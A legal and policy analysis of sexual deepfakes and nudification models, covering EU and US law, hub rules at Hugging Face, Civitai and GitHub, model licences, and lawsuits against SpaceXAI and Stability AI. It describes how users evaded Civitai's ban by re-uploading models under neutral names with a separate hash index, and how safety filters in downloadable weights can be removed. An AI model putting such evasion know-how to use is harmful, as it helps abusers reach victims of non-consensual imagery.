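Shultz and colleagues argue in their October 2026 policy brief for Agora Digital that EU law applies only after the harm is done and depends on victims to find and report the images. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women.

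That measure is broad, since only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of them online at the time. For 22 members, the researchers found "gateway" pages that put a nudification tool next to the member's biography or portrait. Other results were search entries for pages that no longer existed. The brief is therefore better evidence of how widely these sites target politicians than of how many sexual deepfakes they host. Removing images is also not enough, because a gateway page that hosts no fake picture can still send visitors to a tool for making one.

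The researchers mainly criticize the DSA for requiring only very large platforms and search engines to assess risks, while the sites they examined are small and often outside the EU. Those sites only have to respond to notices. The GDPR has no such size limit, but its enforcement also depends largely on complaints, and authorities struggle to reach anonymous operators abroad. The researchers contrast the lack of a fixed EU deadline with the 48-hour rules in the US and the UK.

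Extending the strongest duties to small sites might not solve this. Google Search already has those duties, yet the researchers found 47 entries for the deepfake site CFAKE more than a month after authorities seized its domain. An anonymous operator who ignores notices would probably ignore a duty to assess risks too. The brief's proposals for payment companies, hosts and domain registrars seem more promising, because those businesses are easier to find and a nudification site can't make money without some of them.

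The researchers also want companies to be liable for failing to prevent abuse, an approach already used in British law. Under the UK's bribery law, for example, a company is liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Similar liability would give a hub a reason to improve its checks. But B doesn't act for C, so lawmakers would have to extend this liability to cover abuse by strangers who use a company's service.

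The EU adopted the AI Act ban despite doubts that it needed new rules. According to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, thought existing laws, starting with the DSA, were already enough to secure some compliance.

A stricter law could require hubs to check every upload, but Article 8 currently forbids such a requirement. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the Court of Justice rejected a similar requirement, refusing to let a court make a social network filter all its users' files for copyright infringement, because the filter would have been expensive for the company, intruded on users' privacy and risked blocking lawful material.

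Filtering errors would be a serious problem for a hub because most uploads are lawful. Suppose users upload 10,000 models, of which 100 are abusive, and a filter classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would block 95 abusive models and 495 lawful ones, so more than four in five blocked models would be lawful. Real filters might be more accurate on files with explicit titles and less accurate on neutral likeness models.

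EU law does allow narrower monitoring. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the Court held that a national court that had found a post illegal could order the host to remove copies of it, and equivalent posts that the host could identify without making its own legal assessment. A court could probably order C to block exact copies of B's LoRA on the same basis. An order to block every future model of V would be harder to justify, because C would have to judge whether each one was unlawful.

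## What do hub rules and model licences forbid, and does enforcement work?

Hubs can ban models that no law forbids, because people who upload files agree to the site's terms. Civitai bans every model of a real person. Under the same rule, C could delete B's LoRA of V without deciding whether B made it for sexual images. But V normally can't force C to enforce its rules. People can also repost a deleted file on another hub, and this happened on a large scale after Civitai adopted its ban in 2025.

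### What the hubs ban

| | Hugging Face | Civitai | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Allowed, unless someone uses it for harassment or made it without explicit consent | Allowed for fictional adults, except for some acts and fetishes | Restricted if its main purpose is to arouse or shock |
| Real people | No specific ban on likeness models | No models or images of real people | No specific ban on likeness models |
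| Minors | No sexual content, and uploaders must reduce the risk of misuse | No sexual content | No sexual content and no tools for making it |
| Models, as distinct from images | Judged case by case if they break no specific rule | The ban on real people expressly covers models | Judged by a project's purpose and context |

A LoRA called "V undressed" would probably break all three sets of rules, but one with a neutral title and ordinary portraits would clearly break only Civitai's. 404 Media found nothing in Hugging Face's policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. Yet Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* says the policy is meant to address consent to "how people's identities and expressions are represented", and V's complaint would be the lack of that consent.

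Hugging Face could still delete the neutral LoRA. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of the terms, describes the company's broad discretion to remove content and suspend accounts. The policy is stricter about child sexual exploitation material. Users must take steps to reduce the risk before uploading anything that people could use to generate it. Taken literally, this applies to almost any photorealistic image generator, including A's base model.

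GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" using AI to make NCII or CSAM. Staff may consider a project's settings, marketing, documentation and links, and the help its maintainers give users. The English test for intimate image generators also takes into account the circumstances of an upload. This approach works less well if B uploads a file with no description, because there is little context to judge.

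Hub rules are fairly new, and companies wrote them partly in response to incidents. When Hugging Face staff blocked GPT-4chan in 2022, the company had no content policy that covered it, according to Gorwa and Veale. GitHub had more experience because programmers had long used it to share hacking tools, which help both criminals and those defending against them. In 2019, it removed copies of DeepNude, an app that undressed women in photographs. Civitai faced complaints about sexual images and copyright while still a young company. Gorwa and Veale concluded in 2024 that hubs were regulating themselves without clear legal guidance.

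### Who can enforce a hub's terms?

B's contract is with C. If B breaks the rules, C can delete the file, close B's account and, in principle, sue B. Website terms usually make users responsible for their uploads and disclaim the company's own liability. Many, including GitHub's general terms, also contain an indemnity, which is the user's promise to cover the company's costs if someone sues it over an upload. The current wording of Hugging Face's and Civitai's terms would need checking before anyone relied on an indemnity in them. C could use an indemnity to recover money from B after losing a case to V, but that's worth little if B is anonymous or poor.

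V never agreed to the contract, so C's disclaimers can't limit her claims, but she usually can't enforce C's rules either. American courts generally let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties intended to benefit them. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 could help V if the terms apply, because she might argue that a ban on NCII is meant to benefit the people depicted. However, many contracts exclude such rights, and a term allowing C to remove content doesn't require it to.

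V has a better claim if C makes a promise to her personally. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend posted nude pictures of her in fake profiles, and a Yahoo executive assured her that the company would deal with them. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a claim based on that promise. V should keep any message in which C's staff agree to delete B's file.

Regulators may also be able to hold C to its published rules. Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to enforce their terms diligently and objectively, and in the United States the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers about their practices.

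### Do licences apply to a LoRA?

A's licence may also restrict what B, C and D do with the base model and anything made from it. The terms depend on the model:

- **OpenRAIL licences** cover Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, two widely used base models. They let people use and alter a model except for listed purposes, such as breaking the law, exploiting minors or harassing others. The list does not name sexual deepfakes.
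- **Stability AI's Community License**, which covers its newer models, incorporates a separate use policy. That policy bans intimate images of real people without their consent, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Harassment and Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*.
- **Black Forest Labs' licences** differ between versions of FLUX.1. The "dev" version has a non-commercial licence that forbids unlawful uses. The "schnell" version has the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence with no rules about what people generate.

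The restrictions in all of these licences except Apache are meant to carry over to derivative models. Under OpenRAIL, anyone who shares a derivative must impose the same use restrictions on the next user. Stability AI's licence expressly names low-rank adaptations as derivatives, and the FLUX.1 dev licence covers fine-tuned versions. Developers revise these licences, so anyone relying on one should check the version that came with the file.

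Licence restrictions can easily fail to bind later users. If B uploads the LoRA without a licence and D downloads it from a page with no description, D may never have agreed to any terms. A could then argue that D infringed copyright in the weights, but courts have not settled whether copyright protects numbers that a computer produced through training.

Even if it does, not every breach of a licence infringes copyright. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a breach infringes copyright only if the broken term limits the licence's scope and the conduct involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. If D makes a sexual picture with a lawfully obtained copy, A may have only a contract claim. A has probably lost little money, so it would mainly want a court order or an end to D's licence. V can't bring A's claim, but she could ask A to complain to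 C.

No developer is publicly known to have sued anyone over NCII under one of these licences. The closest example of enforcement is Stability AI's change to its use policy on 31 July 2025, which banned all sexually explicit content. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the site responded by removing fewer than 6,000 images and blocking 563 models and adapters from its hosted generator, though users could still download all of these models and adapters.

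The change did not affect Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL or models derived from SDXL, such as Illustrious and Pony. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, about 79% of the harmful models that named a base model belonged to the Illustrious, Pony or early Stable Diffusion families. Stability AI's tighter rules for its newer models therefore did not cover most of these harmful fine-tunes.

### How Civitai came to ban models of real people

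Civitai originally allowed models of real people, but users could not post sexual images of the person or use the model commercially, and the person could ask for the model to be removed (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*). In late 2023, the site also began letting users offer rewards, called bounties, for new models. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found many requests for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, and at least one for a person with no significant public presence online. The right to request removal is of little use to people who don't know that a model of them exists.

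In December 2023, Civitai stopped its generator from accepting prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms, and introduced an add-on intended to prevent sexual images of minors. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes both measures and users' complaints about a new filter on sexual content. Civitai soon told those users that it had found a potential new computing partner and that the images blocked by the filter "could be back as soon as tomorrow". The new checks applied to the generator, so they didn't affect people who ran downloaded models on their own computers.

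Payment processors, the companies that handle card payments, had more influence. In April 2025, under pressure from them, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes. It also stopped users from earning money from content depicting real people and made this content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

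A month later, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including innocuous ones. The ban covered fan art of fictional characters if it depicted the actor, such as Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, said that payment companies would not continue talks until the site made the change, and that it had to do so that week. It also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU's AI Act, although neither required a hub to delete every likeness model.

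The ban and other moderation seem to have achieved their commercial purpose. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the company launched a version of the site that accepts ordinary card payments through Stripe, and attributes this to improved moderation.

Payment processors acted faster than any court or regulator, but they didn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law or give creators a hearing. The April rules also banned some lawful fiction, including pictures of hypnosis and of guns pointed at people. Pressure from payment processors would probably be less effective on Hugging Face, which depends more on business customers than on selling images to the public.

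### Did the ban reduce access or move it?

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and users organised on Discord, a chat service, to save as many as possible. Some shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the models there in July 2025, under names such as "LORA" and "Test model". Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them, but the volunteers had built a separate website to index them. Visitors could enter a model's old name, old web address or file hash to see sample images and a link to the copy.

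404 Media also reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the copies amounted to roughly a tenth of them. Some of the others may still be available, because 404 Media looked for copies on Hugging Face, and people who had already downloaded a model still had it. The volunteers may also have saved the most popular models first, in which case the copies would account for more than a tenth of past downloads.

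Later evidence shows that this kind of archiving continued. Wang and colleagues followed links from harmful models listed on CivArchive and found 3,820 different files on Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. About 80% of the folders containing them had no description or an empty one. In the survey, 11.99% of harmful models remained accessible after a ban on their original site. Its definition of "harmful" includes copyright infringement and sexual images of fictional characters, so this figure isn't an estimate for NCII.

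Wang and colleagues also describe a "migration" of harmful models to CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai announced its first round of new rules. But CivArchive mostly links to other sites, so the many new entries that day could have come from an automated import rather than from many developers leaving Civitai. The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. These counts can't measure the effect of the ban on depicting real people, because they cover every kind of harmful model and may omit those that Civitai had already deleted.

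The ban probably reduced casual access. Someone who wanted a model of an actress could no longer find it by typing her name into Civitai, and had to know about the index and run the file elsewhere. This fits Maiberg's (2025) prediction in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that the ban would significantly hamper the making of such images, at least for a time. The ban was a smaller obstacle for committed users, who had the files and a community to help them. No study has measured whether the ban led people to make fewer sexual images.

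For V, fast removal may matter more than a broad ban. If C deletes B's LoRA within hours, few people will have a copy to repost. The models that volunteers saved had often been online for months, and Civitai had announced in advance that it would delete them.

### What Hugging Face did about the copies

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions in July 2025, and the models were still online more than a week later. Transformer then sent Hugging Face links to specific models. The company deleted some but left others, including a video model whose description referred to an actress's appearance in a film released when she was 15. It also left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open. A spokesperson said staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules and asked people to report it.

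In 2026, after AI Forensics published its audit of image-editing tools on Hugging Face, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the company to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, a French police service for reporting illegal content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive promised that the site would continue to support open models "from every model builder" (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*).

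Enforcement was still uneven that autumn. In early October, Hugging Face removed a language model advertised in its title for "offensive cyber", meaning hacking, but other models by the same uploader remained (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). The article also links to a June report that the site hosted nudification tools targeting senior American politicians.

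Journalists find these cases by looking for failures, so we can't tell from them how many harmful models Hugging Face removes without publicity. But in both 2025 and 2026, the company removed individual files and left similar ones by the same uploaders. It could easily have improved enforcement by checking the rest of an account after finding one serious violation, especially since a few accounts had uploaded so many of the models.

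### What different moderation methods miss

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering names, tags and descriptions | Files that uploaders openly advertise | Neutral titles and empty pages |
| Matching known files | Exact copies of a banned model | New, altered or merged models |
| Scanning sample images | Famous people and visible sexual content | Private people and files without samples |
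| Gating downloads | Visitors who won't register or accept conditions | Anyone who accepts, and copies posted elsewhere |
| Testing a model's output | Abilities that the page conceals | Hidden trigger words and combinations with other files |

Civitai uses several of these methods. *From Regex to Real-Time* describes text filters that covered 18,000 concepts and their variations at the start of 2025. The company also used LoRAs to stop its generator from combining certain kinds of content. It has since added AI image analysis, celebrity detection, user ratings and a CSAM-detection tool from Thorn, a child-safety organisation. Most of these work on prompts and images, so they are better at controlling the generator than at assessing a downloadable model file.

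Hugging Face could have acted against the Civitai archive by comparing the hashes of the deleted models with those of its own files and removing every match. Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models with their hashes. They gave it to 404 Media, and a reporter used it to find copies on Hugging Face. Volunteers could have evaded hash matching by altering each file slightly, but they would then also have had to update their index.

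Celebrity detection can't protect V if she is a private person, because the system has no reference picture of her. She could supply one, but she would have to trust the hub with data about her face, and she may not know she needs protection until someone has already made a model of her.

A hub that tests the model itself doesn't have to rely on B's description. Wang and colleagues tested 170 harmful models and 18 base models with prompts for harmful images, and an AI system scored the pictures from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The harmful models averaged 3.42 on prompts that matched their purpose, or 3.49 with the trigger words their developers recommended. The base models averaged 3.07. The difference is too small for a hub to identify harmful fine-tunes by their average score. A more useful test for likeness models would be to generate pictures from many varied prompts and check whether the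 same face keeps appearing. The hub could then ask B for evidence that the person is fictional or has consented.

A company of Hugging Face's size could afford to test all the models on its platform. It hosts more than 3 million, according to Huang. Even if all of them were image models and each took a minute to test, the total would be about 50,000 hours of computing. The legal risk of testing for child abuse images is a more serious obstacle than cost. Civitai has committed to testing its models' ability to produce such material only "within the bounds of law".

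No technical test can establish consent. When Civitai announced the 2025 ban, it said it was working with other companies on standards for verifying consent, which might eventually allow some likeness models to return. Such standards could let an adult performer license a LoRA of herself while keeping B's LoRA of V off the site.

### How hub rules affect people who make models

Many creators want clearer rules. In *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 independent creators in the United States who share their image models online. The creators generally supported policies against explicit harms but said they had no clear way to verify that a model was safe. They were also unsure how to divide responsibility between themselves, the developer of the base model and the people who use the finished model.

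Community norms influenced these creators more than formal policies did. They used tools for documenting a model's origins partly to protect themselves and build a reputation. A hub may therefore get better results by involving respected creators in setting its standards than by adding more bans, though this would do little to deter someone like B who intends to cause harm.

Twelve of the 19 creators shared models on private Discord servers, and six shared them nowhere else. Kang and colleagues recruited partly through Discord, so these proportions may not be typical. The creators had legitimate reasons for avoiding large public sites, including to reduce their exposure to risk. But if stricter rules push makers of abusive models onto private servers too, fewer strangers will come across a LoRA of V, and she will be much less likely to find out that it exists.

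## Can victims hold the developer of the base model liable?

V can try to sue A in the United States, but no court appears to have held the developer of an open-weight image model liable for pictures that strangers made with it. Her claim would be much stronger if A ran the model itself and delivered the pictures. In the EU, a new directive will let people injured by defective software claim compensation without proving that its developer was careless. But it covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it exempts much free open-source software.

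### The suit against SpaceXAI and Stability AI

The main American test of this question is a proposed class action in a federal court in California. Three teenagers from Tennessee filed it in March 2026 (Lieff Cabraser, *Class Action Complaint*, 2026). They sued only xAI, now called SpaceXAI. They allege that someone whom one plaintiff, Jane Doe 1, knew and trusted turned ordinary photographs of girls, including her yearbook picture, into sexually explicit images. His Discord server held files of at least 18 other girls, and he traded Jane Doe 1's files on Telegram for sexual images of other minors. Police arrested him in December 2025.

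In July 2026, two more plaintiffs joined the lawsuit, and the group added Stability AI as a defendant. The new plaintiffs' allegations involve men who used Grok. One man allegedly made about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of his stepdaughter, taken when she was about 11, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The plaintiffs say SpaceXAI reported him once without including the generated images, and ignored investigators' requests for his IP address, which could have helped identify him.

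The three Tennessee plaintiffs brought the claims against Stability AI, alleging that an app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". But they had said in their original complaint that the app relied on Grok. The two statements may both be true, because an app can send requests to several models, but the plaintiffs will eventually have to prove which model made their images.

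They also say that Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion knowing that its training data included CSAM, and later weakened its safeguards because users disliked them (CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*). Stability AI replied that it has robust safeguards and called any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong".

Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, describes two proposed nationwide classes, one for each company. The class against Stability AI would include everyone in the United States whose childhood pictures someone turned into sexually explicit content with an app built on the company's models. Victims could struggle to prove they belong to the class, since they rarely know which model an app uses.

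In the separate class action over Grok deepfakes, SpaceXAI's defences have been mostly procedural. The case began in January with Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) and now has four plaintiffs. A judge has refused to pause or transfer it. The company had cited X's terms of service in seeking a move to Texas, and it tried unsuccessfully to stop the plaintiffs from using pseudonyms, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. An argument based on terms of service is of little use against someone like V, who may never have used the tool that produced her picture.

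None of this settles whether a developer owes V anything. The docket of the CSAM case (No. 5:26-cv-02246) may contain a ruling on that point.

### Running a model and releasing one

SpaceXAI has published the weights of some older Grok language models, but not those of its image generator. The plaintiffs allege that xAI's servers generate the picture and send it back even when a customer uses another company's app. If so, the company makes, stores and delivers every image and can see what people request.

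Stability AI's position is different if the app's maker downloaded its weights, because the company then received no prompt, never held the picture, and may not have known that the app existed. But Stability AI also sells access to models on its own servers. If the Tennessee app used that service, Stability AI's position would be much closer to SpaceXAI's.

The original complaint lists safeguards that the plaintiffs call standard in the industry. Many of them work only for a company that runs the model:

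| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | In downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sexual images from the training data | Works | Works until someone trains the model further |
| Hiring experts to attack the model before release | Works, and the developer can fix later discoveries | Works, but the developer can't fix copies already downloaded |
| Training the model on human feedback | Works | Users can train the model again to undo it |
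| Blocking prompts and checking finished pictures | Works | Users can delete the filters |
| Reporting abusive users | Possible | The developer never sees them |

A case against A is therefore mainly about what A did before release, and especially about the training data.

### What did Stable Diffusion's developers know?

The developers of the early Stable Diffusion models trained them on parts of LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to pictures with captions. LAION, a German non-profit, published the list in 2022.

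The developers knew that the data included pornography. In 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had reported finding pornography and images of rape in a smaller LAION dataset. The documentation for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway published in October 2022, acknowledged that LAION-5B contained adult material and that the model was not fit for use in products without further safety measures.

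Plaintiffs would find it harder to show that the developers knew about the CSAM. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected items in LAION-5B, and outside experts confirmed about 1,000 of them. The suspected items were roughly one in 1.8 million links, though the true number was probably higher because his methods could not find everything. His report put every developer on notice, but it does not prove what Stability AI knew when it released the first model in August 2022. For that, the plaintiffs would need earlier evidence, such as internal messages.

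The CSAM may also have contributed less to the harm than one might assume. Thiel explained that a model can combine what it learns from adult pornography with what it learns from ordinary pictures of children, so deleting every abuse image would leave much of the danger in place. A developer would reduce the danger more by removing the pornography, or by keeping pictures of children out of any model trained on it.

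Stability AI soon showed that it could filter out pornography. LAION supplied scores estimating how likely each picture was to be unsafe, and for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI excluded pictures scoring above 0.1 from the training data. Some users were furious, and one called the change "censorship". About two weeks later, version 2.1 raised the threshold to 0.98, which let in far more pictures. The plaintiffs' lawyer Annika Martin says the company removed its guardrails "for profit". Stability AI said at the time that the strict filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, and both explanations could be true.

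Michigan Public also cites research in which scholars at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and other institutions found that people used version 2 much less than the models before and after it, and that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of sexual content. This suggests that the filter had some effect on the images people made with version 2, but that many users avoided the filter by choosing another version.

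Developers now have much less excuse for leaving CSAM in their training data. In April 2024, Stability AI and other companies made commitments with the child-safety organisation Thorn that included removing CSAM from training data. LAION withdrew LAION-5B after Thiel's report and published a new version in August 2024 with 2,236 of the suspect links removed. Runway's copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face the same month, though other copies still circulate.

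### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, V has to prove that A owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her harm. Foreseeability is the easiest part to prove, because sexual misuse of image models is so well documented that a developer releasing one in 2026 can hardly claim it was unforeseeable.

But American courts don't impose a duty just because harm is foreseeable. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that people generally have no duty to protect others from a third party's crimes. The exceptions are for defendants who helped create the danger or who have a special relationship with the victim or the offender. V and A are strangers, so V would have to argue that A created the danger by releasing a model that can make such pictures.

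A would probably cite *Modisette v. Apple* (2018). A driver using Apple's FaceTime video-call app crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her parents argued that Apple had designed a way to lock the app while someone was driving but had failed to use it. The lock they described resembles Stability AI's abandoned filter. A California appeals court held that Apple owed the family no duty and that its design was not the legal cause of the crash. V could reply that a video call is harmless in itself, whereas the sexual picture that A's model produces injures her directly.

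Causation is also difficult to establish, because B and D both acted deliberately. A third party's crime often breaks the chain of causation, but not necessarily if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had led teenagers to race after a disc jockey, forcing another driver off the road. But the station had urged listeners to hurry, and A has not urged anyone to make pictures of V.

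A could also argue that D would otherwise have used another company's model, which is plausible now that so many are available. But if this were a complete defence, every developer could escape liability by pointing to the others, so a court might instead ask whether A's model was a substantial factor in the harm to V.

### Defective design

Strict product liability depends on the product's safety, so V does not have to prove that A was careless. California's rule favours her because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once she shows that the design caused her injury, A has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court considers how serious and likely the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost.

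Stable Diffusion 2.0 gives the plaintiffs good evidence that a safer design was feasible, because Stability AI built and released it. The company could answer that the filter made the model worse at drawing people, and that users could restore its ability to generate nudity with further training. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a safer design doesn't have to stop every abuser, and the person who used the Tennessee app may not have known how to train a model.

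V must also show that a model is a product, since courts have often refused to apply product liability to ideas and information. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over a teenager's suicide, helps her because in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway treated the chatbot app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design. TJLP's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from the plaintiff's side, notes that she also allowed claims against Google to proceed. The theory was that Google was a component supplier because it had helped build its technology into the app.

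A's model is likewise a component of any app that contains it. But a component's supplier is generally liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier substantially helped build it into the final product. Google allegedly worked with the chatbot company, while A may never have heard of the app. The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning.

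Strict liability also normally requires the product to reach its user without substantial change. The original complaint alleges this about Grok, but the plaintiffs can't easily allege it about a Stability AI model if the app's maker fine-tuned the model and deleted its filter. Much may depend on which state's law applies, because some states hold manufacturers responsible for alterations they could have foreseen. If the app contained an unaltered model, this requirement would not be an obstacle.

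A might also rely on the First Amendment. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes how the defendants in *Garcia* cited many cases in which courts dismissed negligence and product liability claims against media companies, but Judge Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. The defence is weak for sexually explicit pictures of an identifiable child, which courts have held are unprotected. It would be stronger if V were an adult, or if she sought an order stopping A from publishing the weights.

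### Federal remedies for child victims

Masha's Law, a federal law, lets victims of certain child sexual abuse crimes claim either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees. If 1,000 members of a class action each won the fixed sum, the defendant would owe $150 million in damages.

The law applies to altered pictures. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a lawyer edited innocent stock photographs of two girls into sexual images to use as exhibits in court. The Sixth Circuit upheld an award of $150,000 to each girl. V could therefore use this law against D if she were a child and the images were sexually explicit.

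The plaintiffs apply the same law to SpaceXAI, arguing that it produced the images, possessed them on its servers and distributed them to customers. The company's main defence will probably be that these crimes require knowledge and that only software handled the images. The plaintiffs respond that the company advertised Grok's "spicy" content and had received reports of abuse. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI reuses abusive images to train Grok. If the plaintiff can prove that, it would be much harder for the company to claim it was unaware.

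This theory doesn't work against A if A only published weights, because A never produced, held or sent a picture of V. V could argue that A aided D's crime, but A would have had to take part in it knowingly. CSAM in A's training data doesn't give V a claim either, because the victims of that possession are the children in those images. A survivor whose abuse images were in the data might have a claim if she could prove that A knew they were there.

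The plaintiffs also rely on a trafficking law that covers companies that benefit from a sex-trafficking venture. They argue that trading CSAM involves "commercial sex acts". This argument seems weak because the perpetrator altered photographs and nobody made the girls perform a sexual act. It is weaker still against a developer that gave its weights away and earned nothing from the perpetrator.

### Public nuisance

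A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the general public shares, such as public health or safety. The plaintiffs argue that AI-generated CSAM harms everyone by making abuse seem normal and by drawing some people towards offending. A private plaintiff usually must show that she suffered a different kind of harm from the rest of the public. V could show this because the pictures are of her.

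Courts disagree about whether nuisance law applies to manufacturers. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to extend nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioids, partly because the company did not control the drugs after selling them.

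SpaceXAI is more exposed under either approach because it promoted sexual content and still controls Grok. A has probably not promoted such content or kept control of its model. A court could not make A end the nuisance by recalling the weights, but it might order A to pay for detecting abuse or supporting victims.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 states that software is a product, which avoids one of the difficulties in American law. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving fault if they prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must adopt it into national law. It therefore doesn't cover Stable Diffusion 1.5 or any other model already on the market.

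Recital 13 of the directive treats AI systems as software but excludes information, such as the content of media files and "mere source code". It does not mention weights. Weights determine what the software does, so a court would more likely treat them as software or a component of it, although A could argue that they are data.

**Open-source software.** The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would normally be exempt, and so would B if B shares LoRAs as a hobby. A company that gives away weights but sells commercial licences is much less likely to be exempt. If a business builds exempt software into a commercial app, then under the directive V can sue the app's manufacturer but not the software's developer.

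Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Where product safety law doesn't define a substantial modification, the change must both increase the risk or create a new hazard, and alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee. Adding nudity to a model that could not produce it probably qualifies, unless A's risk assessment predicted this. This is an odd result, because A may keep more responsibility if it considers misuse carefully. If the modification shifts liability from A to B, and B is an exempt hobbyist, V could have nobody to sue under the directive.

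**Damage.** The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. V could claim for diagnosed depression or post-traumatic stress, for instance, but not for humiliation or loss of privacy alone. Many victims of NCII would therefore need medical evidence to claim.

On causation, the directive is more favorable to V than American law. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the damage, so A can't escape liability just by blaming D. V still has to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. V could try to invoke this presumption by arguing that the model breaks the AI Act's rule on safeguards against nudification.

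A victim has less help if her claim is based on fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to obtain evidence from AI companies and, in some cases, to prove causation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so fault-based claims depend on each country's law.

The UK is not adopting the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, which fits a downloaded model poorly.

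### How strong is V's claim against A?

The table covers the case where A is a company that releases the model after 9 December 2026 and V has a medically recognised injury.

| What A does | American tort claims | The EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a model trained without sexual images, to which B adds nudity | Weak, because A chose the safer design and B undid it | Weak, because B probably made a substantial modification |
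| Releases a model that makes realistic nudes, to which B adds V's face | Arguable, if a court accepts that A owed V a duty | Arguable, because A supplied the sexual capability |
| Releases an image editor that undresses people on request | Stronger, because nobody had to alter it | Stronger, for the same reason |
| Runs that editor as a paid service | Strongest, because A also makes the picture and can block the request | Strongest, because A still controls the product |

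In the second and third cases, V would first have to identify the model. If D deletes his files or uses an app whose operator she can't trace, she may never be able to.

### Should developers pay for what strangers do?

Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) argue in *Deepfake Liability* that victims should be able to sue developers. They say that victims can rarely identify the users who make deepfakes, that those users seldom have money, and that Section 230 protects the platforms that host the deepfakes. They also argue that developers profit from the technology and are best placed to make it safer. Under their proposal, a generative AI tool would have a design defect if it let people easily, anonymously and untraceably make sexual deepfakes of identifiable individuals. Victims could then claim compensation and, in some cases, the developer's profits.

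This argument fits SpaceXAI well, because the company can identify its customers, charge them, and refuse their requests. It fits A less well, because A can't trace people who run its model at home. Early versions of Stable Diffusion came with software that added an invisible watermark to each picture, but users could remove that step from the code. The profits may also go to someone else, such as the operator of a nudify app who paid A nothing.

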